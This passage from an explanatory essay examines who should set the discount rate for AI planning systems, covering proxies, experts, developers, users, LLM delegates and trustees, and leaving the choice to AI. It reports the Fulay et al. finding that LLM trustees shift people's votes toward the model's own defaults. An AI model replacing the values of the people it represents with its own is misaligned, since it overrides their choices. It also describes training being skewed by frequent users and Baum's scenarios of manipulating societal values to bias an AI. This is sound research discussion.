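It is also unclear whether a proxy should ask for a δ of zero. People in 2126 would like their predecessors to save more, but they may be no keener than we are to make sacrifices for the people of 2226, so a proxy for all future people would represent conflicting interests. The strongest case for proxies is probably that they can at least insist that analysts count effects on later people's health, safety and resources, which doesn't require guessing the tastes of people who don't exist yet.

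### Experts

William Nordhaus accused the Stern Review of "Government House utilitarianism", meaning that a small elite was deciding what the whole world should value. The complaint has some merit, but experts do know things that voters and officials need to know. They can estimate growth, find contradictions in a policy, and explain how much a δ of 1.5% reduces the weight given to welfare a century from now, which might change the mind of someone who thought 1.5% was trivial.

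The case for letting experts choose δ is weaker. The surveyed economists and philosophers often accepted the same 2% for incompatible reasons, and a survey can't show which reason is right. Kelleher and Wagner also find that both sides in the Stern–Nordhaus dispute claimed more authority than their methods justified. Stern acknowledged that his welfare calculation left out rights and fair procedures, yet presented prompt and strong action as clearly warranted. Nordhaus pointed out that other ethical views would produce vastly different recommendations, then described warming of 3.4°C by 2200 as "optimal". Each could have presented his ranking as one consideration among several.

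A designer can reasonably take the growth forecast from experts and ask them to check the arithmetic. A designer who also takes δ from them should do so because their arguments are good, and the number of experts who signed a recommendation is weak evidence of that.

### Developers and users

Whoever builds an AI system chooses its discount rate unless they arrange for someone else to do so. Yudkowsky wrote that the people who program an AI don't start out deserving a bigger say than others, and few people would argue that writing the code gives someone the right to decide what we owe to later generations. The practical case for letting developers choose is better, because someone has to set the default values, and a developer can test them before release and publish them.

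Letting users choose the rate mostly works for their own money. If a woman wants her savings invested at a 5% hurdle rate, a planning system has no good reason to substitute a δ of zero. Her authority is much weaker when other people bear the consequences. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its occupants, who gain from a fast journey while most of the harm from the extra energy use falls on others. He cites a study in which the way a vehicle was programmed changed its energy use per mile by 13%. The effect is small for one car but would be enormous across the world's cars, and the people who suffer the pollution would have had no standing in the choice.

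Training can also give some users far more influence than others. Baum says that systems that update with every interaction follow a rule of "vote early and often". Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to write obscenities because a vocal minority kept teaching it to. Suppose a planning system learns its discount rate this way from 100 users. Ten of them want 8% and use it 100 times each, and the other 90 want 2% and use it once each. The average rate across users is 2.6%, but the average across interactions is about 7.5%.

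In such a case nobody has decided that frequent users should count for more. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe that alignment methods often combine people's values implicitly or indirectly. A developer can avoid an accidental rule like this by deciding how to weight users before training starts.

A written specification shows what rate was chosen only if it is precise. An instruction to serve "the user's long-term interests", for example, gives no horizon or δ and mentions no one but the user. A system could follow it perfectly while recommending a profitable investment that floods someone else's town in 80 years. The developer would have to state whose wellbeing counts, how far ahead the system should look, and whether a user or a government may change the rate.

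### Models as delegates and trustees

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model judges people's long-term interests instead of copying their opinions. They took the distinction from political theory, in which a delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee judges independently what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement.

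The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then asked four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) to vote on each person's behalf on 15 issues. Ten issues were contested, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Experts broadly agreed on the other five: carbon emissions, vaccination, free trade, water fluoridation and genetically modified food. Each issue appeared in two opposite wordings.

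As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good each outcome would be for that person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version of the formula used a short-term score and a long-term score:

value = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

Here w is the weight on the long term. The other version used a discount factor and six scores, one for each five-year period over 30 years. A factor of 0.9 per period is equivalent to a discount rate of about 2.1% a year.

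One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored the policy 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored rejecting it 75 and 50. The two options tie when w, the weight on the long term, is one half. The trustee votes no below that weight and yes above it, so whoever sets w decides Maria's vote, even though nothing about her or the policy has changed.

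#### What long-term weighting changed

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion, without mentioning a voter, and call the answer the model's default. On contested issues, weighting the long term heavily brought the votes closer to this default.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
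| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The changes were largest for people whose predicted opinions differed most from the models'. Among Republicans, agreement with the default on contested issues rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while among Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

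On the issues where experts agree, long-term weighting usually moved votes towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican votes matched the expert position 87% of the time, up from 68%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off: a trustee can help people where the evidence is good, but may replace their values with its own where it isn't.

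The experiment can't fully separate these two effects. The models' defaults already agreed with the experts on almost every consensus question, so a trustee that merely followed its own opinion would also have moved towards the experts. A better test would include issues where a model's default is wrong and check whether thinking about the long term corrects it.

A designer who switches from delegate to trustee changes more than the discount rate. Another imaginary voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her family. Her delegate voted against a state pension. Her trustee scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it, so it votes yes whatever the value of w. Her vote changed because the trustee's scores were based on her finances instead of her beliefs about self-reliance.

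GPT-4o mini, the smallest GPT model, was not a reliable trustee. With long-term weighting, it voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters and also to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. The larger models did better on this question, although GPT-4o still contradicted itself for many voters. All four models are old and the voters were imaginary, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current system would treat real people.

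The design's most important limit for long-range policy is that each trustee considers only one voter's wellbeing and that the detailed version stops after 30 years. Even without discounting, a harm in year 31 has no weight, and neither does a harm to later generations unless it affects the voter. A trustee could apply no discount to Maria's future wellbeing and still be indifferent to everyone born after her, so it is not a trustee for the unborn in Pigou's sense.

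### Inferring the public's rate

A government might ask an AI system to estimate what discount rate its citizens want, which would be much cheaper than a survey. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, give a reason to check such estimates against real people's answers. They gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 respondents to a national US survey, then compared the models' answers to 20 climate questions with the respondents' own answers.

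The models' answers varied 27.9% less than those of real Americans, and the models tended to overstate concern in unconcerned groups and understate it in concerned ones. They also predicted that women would be more concerned about the climate than men among White, Hispanic and Black Americans. This was true for White and Hispanic Americans, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men.

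Kim and colleagues did not ask about discount rates, but understating the variance would matter there too. Averaging the discount factors of Weitzman's economists gives $1 million in a century a present value of $123,000. If a model got their mean rate right but understated the variance by 27.9%, Weitzman's formula would give $93,000, about a quarter less, because the model would have left out some of the people with very low rates.

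Kim and colleagues gave the models only each person's demographic details, such as age, sex, race, income and political ideology. Information about people's past climate activism or knowledge of policy might improve the predictions, but the researchers left it out because agencies usually don't have it. By 2024, at least seven US federal agencies used AI tools to analyse public comments. Summarising what people wrote is a different task from guessing their views from a profile, so the study doesn't show that those tools make the same errors.

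### Leaving the choice to the AI system

Baum's 2020 paper reports some writers' hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find a better moral theory than any human has, and explains why designers would still have a choice to make. To work out what people would want if they were wiser, a system needs instructions about whom to include, how long they should reflect, and whether they reflect alone or together. Different instructions could lead to different values of δ.

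Careful reflection may also lead to disturbing conclusions. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after much thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. If a system found that idealised people agreed with Benatar, δ would hardly matter, because there would soon be no later generations to discount. Most people would suspect a fault in the idealisation, but they would then be judging the system's answer by their present values, which the idealisation was supposed to improve on.

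Current models do not appear to be converging on one discount rate. Even among capable models, the rates implied by the EconEvals tests ranged from about 4% to 11%, and those tests concerned a user's money. A government that let an AI choose the rate would in effect choose it when it selected the model.

Another proposal is to count an AI's views alongside everyone else's. Baum takes seriously the argument that a sufficiently advanced AI would deserve standing, but copying makes equal votes unworkable. In a town of 1,000 people, a company could win a majority by running 1,001 copies of one system. If the copies had moral standing, refusing them votes would be unjust, but granting them votes would let whoever owned the computers set the town's discount rate.

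*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people could change society's values in order to change an AI that follows them. A company that profits from quick returns might pay for a campaign that makes the public less concerned about the distant future, and an AI that takes its discount rate from the public would then report a higher rate. Baum warns that someone could also change who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. He recommends rules to limit harmful manipulation, but they require an ethical judgement about which attempts to change people's minds are harmful. A system that only measures the public's discount rate can't make that judgement, because it can't distinguish a shift caused by an advertisement for quick profits from one caused by a philosopher's lecture on impartiality.
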